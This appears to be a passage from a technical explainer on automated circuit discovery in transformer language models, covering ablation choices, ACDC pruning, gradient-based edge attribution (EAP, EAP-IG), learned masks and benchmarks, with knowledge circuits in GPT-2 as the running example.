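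KL divergence also counts changes that have nothing to do with the fact, such as a shift from "the" to "a". The log-probability of the answer is more practical because it needs neither a wrong answer for comparison nor a match across the whole vocabulary. It also suits the broad question of what the model needs in order to say "French". Its main fault is that pruning by this score always removes edges that make the answer less likely.

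Hit@10 would be a poor score for the search. Cutting a single edge usually doesn't move an answer into or out of the top ten, so most edges would appear to have no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous scores for finding components and consider discrete ones acceptable for checking a finished circuit. Yao and colleagues likewise use a continuous score for the search and Hit@10 to check the finished circuit.

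### Zeros, averages and other prompts

Researchers commonly choose one of three replacements for the vector that a cut edge carries:

- **Zero ablation** replaces the vector with zeros. Yao and colleagues use this.
- **Mean ablation** replaces it with the average of the vectors that the edge carries over a set of prompts.
- **Resample ablation** replaces it with the vector from one other prompt, usually a corrupted prompt of the same form but with a different answer.

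In a transformer, an output of zero does not mean "no information". Suppose that one number in a head's output averages 5 and always stays between 4.8 and 5.2, whatever country the prompt mentions. Later layers have been trained on values close to 5. Replacing the number with its average changes it by at most 0.2 and removes any information it carries about the country. Replacing it with zero changes it by about 5 and gives later layers an input unlike any they received in training. The answer may then get worse even if the head contributes nothing to recalling the fact. Hanna and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that zero ablation can break a model in this way even when the ablated nodes are unimportant.

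An average is usually closer to normal, but it can be a vector that no real prompt produces. Conmy and colleagues prefer resample ablation because it uses vectors from an actual run of the model. Hanna and colleagues consider averages a reasonable alternative and expect similar results from them. Even with resample ablation, a partly cut model can combine vectors from two prompts in ways that never occur in a normal run.

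There is some direct evidence that abnormal inputs distort the results, though it comes from random noise rather than zeros. Zhang and Nanda repeated the causal tracing of Meng and colleagues on 145 pairs of factual prompts, but instead of adding noise to the subject, they replaced it with another subject, such as the Colosseum in place of the Eiffel Tower. With noise, the effect of restoring the MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16, and this peak was two to five times as high as the one with a different subject.

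Zhang and Nanda looked for the reason in the indirect-object task. On normal prompts, the name mover heads gave the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. When they added noise to the second occurrence of the other name, the heads split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. The noise had disrupted how the heads work as well as removing information from the prompt. Zhang and Nanda have the same concern about any method that gives a model's layers unfamiliar inputs, including ablation, but they do not conclude that the earlier findings were illusory.

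### Which question each replacement answers

The replacement also determines what information the cut removes. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation remove only what varies between the prompts. Information that is the same in all the prompts still passes along the cut edges.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". If the replacement comes from an Italian version of the sentence, the experiment finds the parts of the model that process the language of the text. A replacement from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that process the landmark. Replacing "in the city of" with "in the country of" finds the parts that determine which attribute of the Colosseum the model looks up.

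The same applies to "The official language of France is":

- With zeros, a cut edge loses everything it carried about the prompt, including the grammar, the topic, the relation and the subject.
- With "The official language of Japan is", it still carries the information that the answer should be a language. Only the difference between France and Japan is lost, so the experiment isolates the subject.
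- With "The capital city of France is", it still carries information about France but loses the request for a language. This isolates the relation.

Each of these prompts makes the search miss some edges. If the search compares France with Japan, a head that promotes languages in general sends much the same vector for both. Cutting its edges then changes little, so the search drops them from the circuit even though the model can't answer without them. The new prompt must also have a different answer. Monaco couldn't replace France, because its official language is also French.

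Suitable prompt pairs take some work to find. Zhang and Nanda required the old and new subjects to have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one prompt matched a position in the other. This is fairly easy for some relations. Hanna and colleagues made 190 examples from capitals and countries, in which "Tirana, the capital of" might be paired with "Brasilia, the capital of". They scored such a pair by the logit of "Albania" minus the logit of "Brazil". Zero ablation combined with the log-probability of the answer needs no second prompt, so it is easy to apply to all 47 relations.

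The information that mean ablation removes depends on which prompts go into the average. An average over prompts about many countries and their official languages removes the particular country but keeps the topic. An average over ordinary web text would also remove much of the topic.

Miller and colleagues therefore regard the ablation as part of the task. They suggest using zeros if the indirect-object circuit should include the mechanism that decides a name comes next, and averages if it should include only the choice between names. By the same reasoning, the circuits of Yao and colleagues show which connections GPT-2 needs to continue the sentence with "French", and some of those connections may only keep the sentence grammatical. To find the ones that distinguish France from other countries, researchers would have to repeat the search, replacing cut edges with values from sentences about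 other countries.

### A test on compiled circuits

One result seems to favour zeros as the replacement for a cut edge. Conmy and colleagues tested their search on two tiny transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that translates a known program into weights. Because the program is known, researchers can work out which connections it uses. One program reverses a list, and the other calculates the proportion of items so far that are the letter x. The correct circuits have 15 and 10 edges respectively.

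With zeros, the search recovered both circuits perfectly, scoring 1.000 on the agreement measure described above. With values from other inputs, it scored only 0.200 for reversing a list and 0.679 for the proportion of x's. On the language tasks, values from other prompts worked better than zeros. Agreement was 0.869 compared with 0.539 on the indirect-object task, and 0.853 compared with 0.701 on the task about years.

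Miller and colleagues explained the toy results. In the program that counts x's, one edge carries only the positions of the items, which are the same for every input of a given length. Replacing the edge's value with its value from another input changes nothing, so the search cuts the edge. Replacing it with zeros destroys the positions, so the search keeps the edge. The list of "correct" edges included this one because the list was based on zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuits for resample ablation and searched with the same kind of ablation, all three methods they tested recovered the circuits perfectly. Zeros therefore scored perfectly because the search and the list of correct edges both used zero ablation, which does not show that zeros are generally better.

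The language results need similar caution, because the researchers who found those circuits by hand had often used averages or values from other prompts as replacements. But zeros also did worse on a test that does not depend on those hand-found circuits. Conmy and colleagues ran the search with both replacements, at the same threshold, on a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. Zeros produced a circuit of 177 edges with a KL divergence of 3.35 from the full model, while values from other prompts produced one of 98 edges with a divergence of 0.67.

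Researchers still use zeros in 2026, and the choice does not always change their conclusions. Li and Subramani ablated sets of heads, MLPs and neurons with zeros in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiments with averages. But they were comparing how much accuracy fell when they removed whole sets of components, which is a coarser measurement than testing whether removing one edge lowers the right answer's probability by 1%.

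## Pruning the graph one edge at a time

After researchers choose the facts, the score and the replacement values, they search for the circuit with a short loop. Conmy and colleagues call this method ACDC, for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. Their version uses the KL divergence from the full model as the score and takes the replacement values from corrupted prompts.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store what every edge carries.
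2. List the nodes from output to input, so that each node comes before the nodes that feed into it.
3. Take the first node and cut one of its incoming edges, putting the stored value in its place.
4. Run the graph on the original prompts and measure its divergence from the full model.
5. If the divergence has risen by less than the threshold τ because of this cut, make the cut permanent. Otherwise put the edge back.
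6. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges and then for the next node, always continuing with the reduced graph.

If G is the full model, H is the graph that remains at some point and e is the edge under test, the search removes e when

KL(G, H without e) − KL(G, H) < τ

The search therefore tests each edge by what it adds to the remaining graph, which may already have lost thousands of other edges.

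Working backwards from the output saves computation because, by the time the search reaches a node, it has already kept or removed each of the node's outgoing edges. If none remain, the node cannot affect the answer, and the search can remove all its incoming edges at once. For a head in layer 20 of GPT-2 medium, that is 324 edges, or three times as many if the head has separate query, key and value inputs.

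### The settings of Yao and colleagues

Yao and colleagues ran this software with zeros, their log-probability score and thresholds of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005.

Yao and colleagues' formula is slightly misleading. It subtracts the log-probability after a cut from that of the full model, but they most likely used the rule in ACDC, which compares each graph with the one just before it. They describe updating the circuit after each removal. Also, if the search compared every cut with the full model, the finished circuit could be at most τ worse than the model on the facts used to find it. A total loss of at most 0.02 could hardly explain why the circuit for the inside colours of fruit has the right answer among its top ten tokens for only 20% of those facts, compared with 100% for the full model.

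### Two edges that can replace each other

Suppose that edges a and b can each carry the answer "French" to the output. The log-probability of "French" is −0.200 with both edges in place, −0.205 with either one cut, and −2.5 with both cut. In ordinary probabilities, these are 82%, 81% and 8%. With τ = 0.01, the search proceeds as follows:

| Edge tested | Log-probability before | Log-probability after | Loss | Decision |
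|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −0.200 | −0.205 | 0.005 | Cut |
| b | −0.205 | −2.5 | 2.295 | Keep |

The circuit contains edge b and works almost as well as the full model. If the search had tested b first, it would have kept edge a instead. Both circuits produce the answer, but neither shows that the model has two ways of producing it.

Scoring each edge separately against the full model gives a worse result. Edges a and b then each have a score of 0.005, so a threshold of 0.01 discards both and the probability of "French" falls to 8%. Many researchers avoid a fixed threshold. The usual procedure, according to Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, is to rank the edges by score and keep the smallest top-ranked set that reproduces enough of the model's behaviour, generally at least 80%. This would eventually bring back a or b, but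 only after including every edge with a score above 0.005, even if that edge isn't needed.

Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer to demonstrate the problem. It has two heads, which output x and y, and an MLP that computes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result is 1 if either head outputs 1, and 0 if both output 0, so the MLP acts as an OR gate. ACDC found only one of the gate's two inputs. A method that ranks components by their gradients found neither.

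In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compare the OR gate with two other arrangements. In an AND gate, the model needs both inputs, so cutting either does damage and the search keeps both. In what they call an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately, and the search keeps both if their contributions are large enough.

Chen, Yang and colleagues also propose handling OR gates by running the experiment in the other direction as well. They start from a corrupted run and restore the original value of one edge at a time. Restoring a alone brings "French" back, and so does restoring b alone, so both edges now count as important. This reverse search misses part of an AND gate, because restoring one of two necessary inputs has no effect. They therefore combine the two directions, which requires a second measurement for every edge. In GPT-2 small,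 the combined circuits also varied less from run to run. Among circuits of 1,000 edges for the indirect-object task, two ordinary ACDC circuits differed by about 22 more edges, on average, than two combined ones.

The order of testing matters in real models too. By default, ACDC tests later layers before earlier ones and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. The head numbers are only labels, so the order within a layer is arbitrary. Chen, Jin and colleagues shuffled the heads within each layer and repeated the search on the indirect-object task in GPT-2, using the same threshold each time. The circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges were in all of them and 608 were in at least one. With zeros as the replacement, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, but only 302 edges were in all of them and 6,951 were in at least one.

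An edge missing from a knowledge circuit may therefore still help the model recall the fact, because the search may have removed it only as a result of testing it before its substitute. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select. This gives a more stable circuit but does not solve the problem of substitutes. If three edges can each do the same job and each survives in a third of the runs, a majority rule removes all three. The amount of this redundancy in real models bears on whether a fact has its own circuit at all.

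### Small losses add up

The threshold limits the damage from each cut, but the damage can add up. Yao and colleagues removed about 80,000 edges from the graph of GPT-2 medium, leaving a circuit of a few hundred. At τ = 0.005, these removals could together lower the log-probability by up to 400 nats. (Losing one nat divides a probability by about 2.7.) If the graph has separate query, key and value inputs, the maximum is almost 1,160 nats.

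Such a limit still allows the probability of "French" to fall to chance. Picking one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens at random gives "French" a log-probability of −10.8. A model that starts at 50% would reach that level after losing about 10 nats, which could happen over 2,000 cuts of just under 0.005 nats each.

Actual losses are much smaller, because most edges have hardly any effect on a given fact and some cuts make the right answer more likely. Conmy and colleagues report figures for the small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The table compares these with the largest divergence each threshold would have allowed.

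| Graph | Edges | Largest divergence allowed | Measured divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | – | 0 | 0.48 |
| Search with τ = 0.005 | 258 | 5.6 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Search with τ = 0.095 | 34 | 128 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Circuit found by hand | 37 | – | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The measured divergence is far below the limit in both searches, but it is 66 times the threshold τ in one and 13 times in the other. Researchers cannot tell how good a circuit is from τ alone, so they have to run the finished circuit by itself.

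Gradual loss is a particular concern for facts because a model may spread the information over many components. Suppose that 500 edges each add 0.004 to the log-probability of "French". At τ = 0.01, the search cuts all of them, and the probability falls from 82% to 11%. Testing in sequence keeps one of two edges that can substitute for each other, but it does not prevent gradual loss.

An alternative is to limit the total loss. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a search that removes a component only if the whole remaining circuit still meets a fixed standard of faithfulness. It also goes through the graph repeatedly until it can remove nothing more, whereas ACDC makes a single pass. More passes can help because an edge that was useful when tested may become useless once the search cuts everything the sending node depended on.

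However, a total limit makes the order of deletion more important. Deleting the first edges tested can use up the whole limit, and the search must then keep every edge whose removal does any harm. *LAWFUL* (2026) therefore tries eight random orders and keeps the smallest circuit that stays within the limit. No other single component that the search was free to delete can be removed from this circuit without exceeding the limit, but a smaller circuit that none of the eight orders reached may still exist.

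### Tests against known circuits

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC mainly by checking whether it could find circuits that people had already worked out by hand. In their best-known result, on the year-completion task in GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that earlier researchers had found, and they covered all five of its component types.

This precision is impressive, but the search recovered only about a quarter of the hand-made circuit, which has 262 edges in the form that Conmy and colleagues used. Some of the missing edges may be unnecessary, since the people who found the circuit could have included too many. A bigger reservation is that the result shows how well the search can work at a good setting, but someone studying a new task does not know which setting is good. The run used τ = 0.01585 and scored edges by a difference in probabilities.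 In the earlier comparison, this score did no better than guessing over the whole range of thresholds.

On the indirect-object task, a run with τ = 0.0575 found nine heads, all of which belong to the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues. These nine heads were enough to do the task, but the search missed whole groups of heads, including the negative name movers.

Conmy and colleagues also tested whether ACDC finds circuits that don't exist. They shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained model, which destroys its abilities, and then searched the scrambled model for a circuit that behaves like the original model. This search should fail, and ACDC did much worse on the scrambled model than on the trained one. Two rival methods were somewhat more likely to find nonexistent circuits.

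They concluded that ACDC is "not robust", because its success depends heavily on the score and on the corrupted prompts. In one experiment, even reversing the usual order of the heads within each layer improved the results.

The tests most relevant to knowledge circuits combined zeros with a score for the right answer. In these tests, agreement with the hand-made circuits was 0.929 for Python documentation, but only 0.491 for the years and 0.447 for indirect objects, both no better than guessing. The earlier caution about judging zeros by hand-made circuits also applies, and these tests scored the difference between right and wrong answers, whereas Yao and colleagues used log-probability. Still, the results give little reason to assume that the search works well with these settings.

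None of those tasks requires a fact about a named subject. The nearest example is a study of sentences like "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", where GPT-2 small has to know that Dave is usually a man's name to continue with "he". Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC, with τ = 0.05 and separate nodes for several tokens, found a route on which MLPs mattered more than in the indirect-object task. Early components process the name, two heads carry the result to the word "is", and two later heads carry it to the end. No finished circuit existed for comparison, so the researchers ran the model with nothing ablated and confirmed that these heads attend to the expected words.

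### Choosing the threshold

Yao and colleagues warn that a high threshold can leave the circuit incomplete and that a low one can fill it with unnecessary nodes. The Python example shows what a high threshold does. At τ = 0.095, the circuit on average gives a wrong variable name a higher logit than the right one. It also lacks a supporting head that people had found by hand and that returns at τ = 0.005. (The hand-made circuit favours wrong names almost as strongly, so agreement with earlier work would not have exposed the problem.)

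A threshold that is too low is harder to recognise, because the circuit still works well. The sign is that raising τ removes many edges but hardly affects performance. The extra components may also have no identifiable role. Conmy and colleagues found unfamiliar heads in a 443-edge circuit for the indirect-object task, at τ = 0.00398. These heads may be an example, although the original circuit could have been incomplete.

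The practical approach is to run the search at several thresholds and plot the number of edges against the divergence on held-out prompts. Researchers can then look for the point after which adding edges barely reduces the divergence. If there is no clear point, the choice depends on how much divergence they will accept.

Lowering τ can also make the search keep edges that substitute for each other. In the example with edges a and b, removing the first one worsens the score by 0.005, so the search keeps both at any lower threshold. If b were a perfect replacement for a, removing a would not change the score, and the search would not keep both at any positive threshold.

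A threshold that suits one set-up may not suit another. In the experiment by Chen, Jin and colleagues, the same τ gave circuits six times as large with zeros as with values from other prompts. Yao and colleagues adjusted τ for each type of knowledge, and their circuits range from 92 edges for people's native languages to 573 for the antonyms of adjectives. Some of this difference may come from the thresholds, so it does not show that antonyms need a more complicated mechanism.

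### The cost of testing every edge

Using the NVIDIA A800 graphics processor, Yao and colleagues needed one to two days to prune the graph for each type of knowledge in GPT-2 medium. The larger version of the graph has about 232,000 edges, so this is less than a second per edge. All 47 relations in their dataset would take between seven weeks and three months if they ran one after another. Each additional threshold would take as long again, because every decision depends on the earlier ones and the search has to be rerun. For the same reason, researchers cannot simply divide the edges among many processors.

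The search is faster on smaller problems. Conmy and colleagues ran the search for the nine-head circuit in GPT-2 small in eight minutes, using 50 prompts and a graph without separate query, key and value inputs. Some runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges took several hours. Larger models take longer to search because they have many more edges and each test is slower. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports about five hours for a single prompt in GPT-2 large.

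*PAHQ* (2025) speeds up each test by storing all of the model except the component under investigation at lower numerical precision. This cut ACDC's running time by up to 80%, which would reduce two days to about ten hours. It does not reduce the number of tests, so many researchers have turned to gradient-based methods, which estimate the effects of all the edges at once. *Discursive Circuits* (2025), a study of how statements in a text relate to each other, used one of these methods on GPT-2 medium and needed about a minute per relation.

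## Faster ways to decide which edges to keep

ACDC runs the model again for every edge it tests. Gradients make most of these runs unnecessary. A single pass from the model's output back to its input, as in training, gives the gradient, or slope, of a score with respect to every number in the calculation. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used these gradients to estimate the effect of cutting each edge, a method they call edge attribution patching (EAP).

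### Estimating every edge at once

Take an edge from node u to node v. Let z be u's output on the original prompt, z′ its output on the corrupted prompt, and L a loss such as the logit difference with its sign reversed. The estimated change in L from cutting the edge is

EAP score = (z′ − z) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

The first factor is the change in what v receives, and the second is how strongly the loss responds to a small change there. The dot multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. This is a first-order estimate because it assumes the loss changes linearly between z and z′.

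The method needs one run on the corrupted prompt, one on the original prompt, and one backward pass. All edges out of u share one difference, and all edges into v share one gradient. So in GPT-2 medium, with separate query, key and value inputs, 409 differences and 1,177 gradients are enough to compute all 231,877 scores.

In the earlier two-number example, cutting the edge from the head to the MLP changes the MLP's input by (0, −2). The MLP copies the second number into the first place, so the slope of the answer's logit with respect to that input is (0, 1). The product is −2, which matches the logit's actual drop from 3 to 1. The estimate is exact here because this MLP responds linearly over the whole range.

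On the task of completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues compared estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP) with the measured effects of replacing each edge's value. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects and were typically about twice as large. Even so, on average across three tasks, EAP recovered the hand-made circuits better than ACDC did.

Recovering a hand-made circuit is a weak test of a circuit-finding method. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-made circuit for identifying indirect objects. When they ran it on its own, its faithfulness was 0%.

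### How a flat curve hides an edge

Suppose an edge carries a single number, which is 5 on the prompt about France and 0 on the corrupted one. The logit of "French" rises by 1 for each unit of this number up to 2.5 and then stays flat. Cutting the edge lowers the logit by 2.5, but the EAP score is zero because the gradient at 5 is zero.

A confident model causes a milder version of the problem if the score is a log-probability. If "French" has a probability of 99% and cutting an edge lowers its logit by 5, the probability falls to 40% and the log-probability falls by 0.91, but EAP predicts a fall of 0.05. The method fails completely with KL divergence, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero before any cut, so every gradient is zero and every edge gets the same score.

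Hanna and colleagues' solution, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), measures the slope at several points between the two prompts. Let e and e′ be the token embeddings of the original and the corrupted prompt. The researchers run the model on m blends of the two and average the gradients:

EAP-IG score = (z′ − z) · (1/m) · the sum over k = 1, …, m of ∂L(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)) / ∂(input of v)

With m = 1, this is EAP. With m = 5, the number on the edge in the example takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 if it changes in step with the blend. The slope is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4. Multiplying by the change of −5 gives an estimated fall of 2, close to the true fall of 2.5.

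Five steps take about five times as long as EAP, which is still very little time. Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 steps on three tasks and found that with any number above two, the circuits were about equally faithful. Averaging the gradients at the two ends worked nearly as well, and EAP-IG beat it on only one of six tasks. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using the gradient at the corrupted end, rather than from following the curve closely.

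### Capitals and countries

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and direct patching in GPT-2 small. Direct patching replaces each edge's value in turn and measures the effect on the otherwise intact model. The other two methods estimate this effect.

One of the six tasks is factual recall, with the 190 prompts about capital cities mentioned earlier. The full model's logit difference is 6.12 on the original prompts (b) and −6.72 on the corrupted ones (b′). If m is the difference for a circuit, then

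faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Hanna and colleagues set a faithfulness target of 0.85, which a circuit would reach with a logit difference of about 4.2. They built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges from each set of scores. At every size, EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful than EAP's by at least 0.2, or about 2.6 logits. Direct patching tests every edge individually, but it was not clearly better than EAP-IG. For the reverse task ("Albania, whose capital"), Hanna and colleagues used an EAP-IG circuit of 300 edges, less than 1% of the graph.

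The other tasks gave mixed results. On identifying indirect objects, direct patching soon passed 0.8 faithfulness, while EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6 when they used the logit difference. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges because EAP scored the edge from the embedding to the first MLP too low. On prompts like "diamonds, and other", where the answer is a category such as "gems", EAP-IG with KL divergence was fully faithful by 2,000 edges. EAP was only half as faithful at that point, and direct patching was not fully faithful either. Hanna and colleagues warn that EAP-IG may have done so well here because it left out heads that work against the answer.

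EAP-IG did better than EAP on roughly the top 50 edges, which are the ones a circuit depends on most. But its errors in estimating effects were not consistently smaller than EAP's, and its ranking of all the edges matched direct patching less well.

### From scores to a circuit

The simplest way to turn scores into a circuit is to sort the edges by absolute score and keep the top n, as Syed and colleagues did. This can select a strong edge but omit the weak one that connects it to the output. Suppose the edge from a layer-7 head to a layer-14 head scores 0.8, the edge from the layer-14 head to MLP 17 scores 0.1, and the edge from MLP 17 to the output scores 0.5. Keeping the top two edges drops the one that scores 0.1. The layer-14 head then has no route to the output, so the edge that scores 0.8 has no effect.

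Hanna and colleagues therefore use a greedy search. It starts with only the output node and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. In the example, it adds 0.5, then 0.1, then 0.8, which makes one connected path. They found that this gives more faithful circuits than taking the top n edges. However, the search can reach a strong edge behind a weak one only after it has added all the available edges that score higher than the weak one.

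The greedy search guarantees a route to the output but not from the input. A head without incoming edges receives only corrupted values, so Hanna and colleagues delete such heads after the search. On the verb task, this removed everything in EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits.

EAP, EAP-IG and direct patching all score each edge separately against the full model, so they don't account for edges that can replace each other. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to shrink the graph and then running ACDC on the remaining edges. On the Python task, this recovered the hand-made circuit better than EAP alone.

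### Learning which edges to keep

Another approach chooses all the edges together by training. The formula for cutting an edge has a switch i, which is either 1 (keep) or 0 (cut). *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* replaces this switch with a mask that can take any value from 0 to 1. It keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the masks by gradient descent, using a loss that combines the KL divergence from the full model with a penalty for keeping too many edges. It then rounds each mask to 0 or 1. The method also has a mask for each node, because with edge masks alone it had trouble removing enough edges.

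The table shows results for GPT-2 small on indirect-object prompts with varied wording. Each method ran on one NVIDIA H100 processor and removed about 96.6% of the edges, leaving roughly 1,100.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

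Edge Pruning's time hardly grows because the number of training steps is fixed. Its advantage was small when the prompts all used the same wording, and the comparison did not include EAP-IG.

The same researchers applied it to CodeLlama-13B, whose graph has 3.9 million edges. ACDC would need 45 days for a graph that size, at one second per edge. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False". When the prompt contained an instruction, a circuit of 1,041 edges was right 79.25% of the time, compared with 82% for the full model. With solved examples in the prompt, a circuit of 1,464 edges reached 87.25%, compared with 89.25%. Finding these circuits took 32 H100 processors. The researchers add that a circuit can match a model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them. Learned masks are particularly prone to this because training rewards any combination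 of edges that gives the right output.

*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DiscoGP, which extends mask learning to individual weights. The three parts of its loss favour a circuit that gives the full model's answer, leaves the rest of the model doing no better than guessing, and has few weights and edges. DiscoGP sets the edges and weights it removes to zero.

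They tested it in GPT-2 small on 9,543 knowledge triples from 12 relations, with prompts such as "The capital city of Canada is".

| Method | Edges kept | Weights kept | Accuracy of the circuit | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 2.55% | 100% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| DiscoGP, edges only | 3.15% | 100% | 96.6% | 0.34% |
| DiscoGP, edges and weights | 2.09% | 3.25% | 98.5% | 0.31% |

ACDC's failure is striking, but the test may have been unfair to it. Yu and colleagues say ACDC replaces values with those from other inputs, yet they test its circuits by replacing values with zeros. A circuit found with the milder replacement can easily fail under the harsher one. DiscoGP is trained to match GPT-2's answers, whether or not they are true, so its score of 98.5% presumably does not mean that GPT-2 knows nearly all of these facts.

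Unlike other knowledge circuits, the weight masks show which weights inside an MLP the model needs. But they still keep nearly three million weights, or 3.25% of GPT-2 small's weights outside the embeddings. The circuits for facts may have few edges, but these seem to reach most of the model, since the circuits included 81% of the graph's nodes, compared with 17% for indirect objects.

### Relevance patching and the benchmarks

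Gradient estimates are least accurate for MLPs, and this inaccuracy is a particular problem when studying how models recall facts. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) measured how well estimates for whole components matched direct patching on 100 indirect-object prompts. For the MLP outputs in GPT-2 large, estimates from ordinary gradients had a correlation of 0.006 with direct patching, compared with 0.956 for their own method, relevance patching.

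Relevance patching uses the same three passes as EAP but changes the backward one. It treats some non-linear parts of the model as constants, including the divisor in layer normalisation. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1, and relevance patching holds Φ(x) fixed. At x = −0.75, GELU's output is −0.17 and its slope is almost zero. The ordinary gradient therefore predicts almost no change in output when x changes to 0, although the output rises by 0.17. With Φ(−0.75) fixed at 0.227, the predicted rise is 0.75 × 0.227 = 0.17, which is correct.

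Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested their method on components and sparse features, not on edges between heads and MLPs. Their rule for attention may work poorly for edges because it holds the attention weights constant. Taken literally, the rule would give every edge into a query or key a score of zero, so a head that affects the answer only by changing where a later head attends would seem unimportant.

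Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a common test for such methods, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit with a share k of the model's edges, the two measures are

- circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫ f(k) dk
- circuit–model distance (CMD) = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. A circuit that outperforms the full model raises CPR, which is better, but also raises CMD, which is worse. CPR suits a search for whatever helps the model answer, such as that of Yao and colleagues. CMD suits an explanation of everything the model does on the task, including what it does badly.

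The table gives some CMD scores, all with replacement values from other prompts. The colour questions are multiple-choice and contain their own answer.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Colour questions, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Direct patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
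| A learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

EAP-IG did best on average across all tasks and models. Direct patching did surprisingly poorly in Qwen, but Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. They also point out that measuring edges one at a time may not predict the effect of cutting many together.

The benchmark has two limitations for knowledge circuits. None of its circuit tasks involves completing a fact about a named subject, and the nearest is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on school science. Its measures also give very small circuits almost no weight. If a method's circuits failed completely at sizes up to 3% of the edges and were perfect at larger sizes, its CMD would be only 0.03. The circuits of Yao and colleagues contain at most 0.25% of the edges.

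*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that three teams entered in a public round of the benchmark. One team averaged the scores from EAP, two forms of EAP-IG, and Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG's scores. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, this raised CPR to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG. Averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits' margin in favor of the right name was more than twice the full model's, so the higher CPR is not evidence that they describe the model better.

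Another team recalculated EAP-IG's scores on many resamples of the prompts and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. It also reserved a share of the circuit for edges that help the answer, and chose edges by integer linear programming instead of greedily. Its CMD scores were usually as good as EAP-IG's or slightly better, but on colour questions in Llama 3.1 8B its score was worse, at 0.45 compared with EAP-IG's 0.14. Arad and colleagues suggest that removing inconsistent edges makes a circuit behave more like the whole model.

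*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) applied EAP-IG to sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which call for a person rather than a thing. Qwen 3 4B needed 1.74% of its edges to reach 85% faithfulness, while GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B needed between 7% and 13%. Circuit size can therefore differ severalfold between models, even with the same method, task and faithfulness target.

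### Why one circuit has 92 edges and another 20,000

The circuits Yao and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium have between 92 and 573 edges. Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, kept 20,000 edges in the same model. Both groups study factual recall and call the result a knowledge circuit. The table compares their choices and those of Hanna and colleagues for countries and capitals.

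| | Yao and colleagues | Ou and colleagues | Hanna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small |
| Edges kept | 92 to 573 | 20,000 | 300 |
| Share of the graph | 0.04% to 0.25% | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| Method | ACDC | EAP-IG, top n | EAP-IG, greedy |
| Replacement | Zeros | Other prompts | Other prompts |
| Facts | Existing knowledge | Mostly about invented people | Existing knowledge |
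| Stopping rule | Loss threshold τ for each edge | Over 70% of the model's performance | At least 85% faithfulness |

The stopping rule probably matters a lot. ACDC stops once it has tested every edge, however badly the remaining circuit performs. Ou and colleagues had to keep enough edges to preserve 70% of the model's performance. Their circuit sizes are round numbers (8,000 edges for GPT-2 small and 50,000 for two larger models), so the circuits seem larger than they needed to be to reach 70%.

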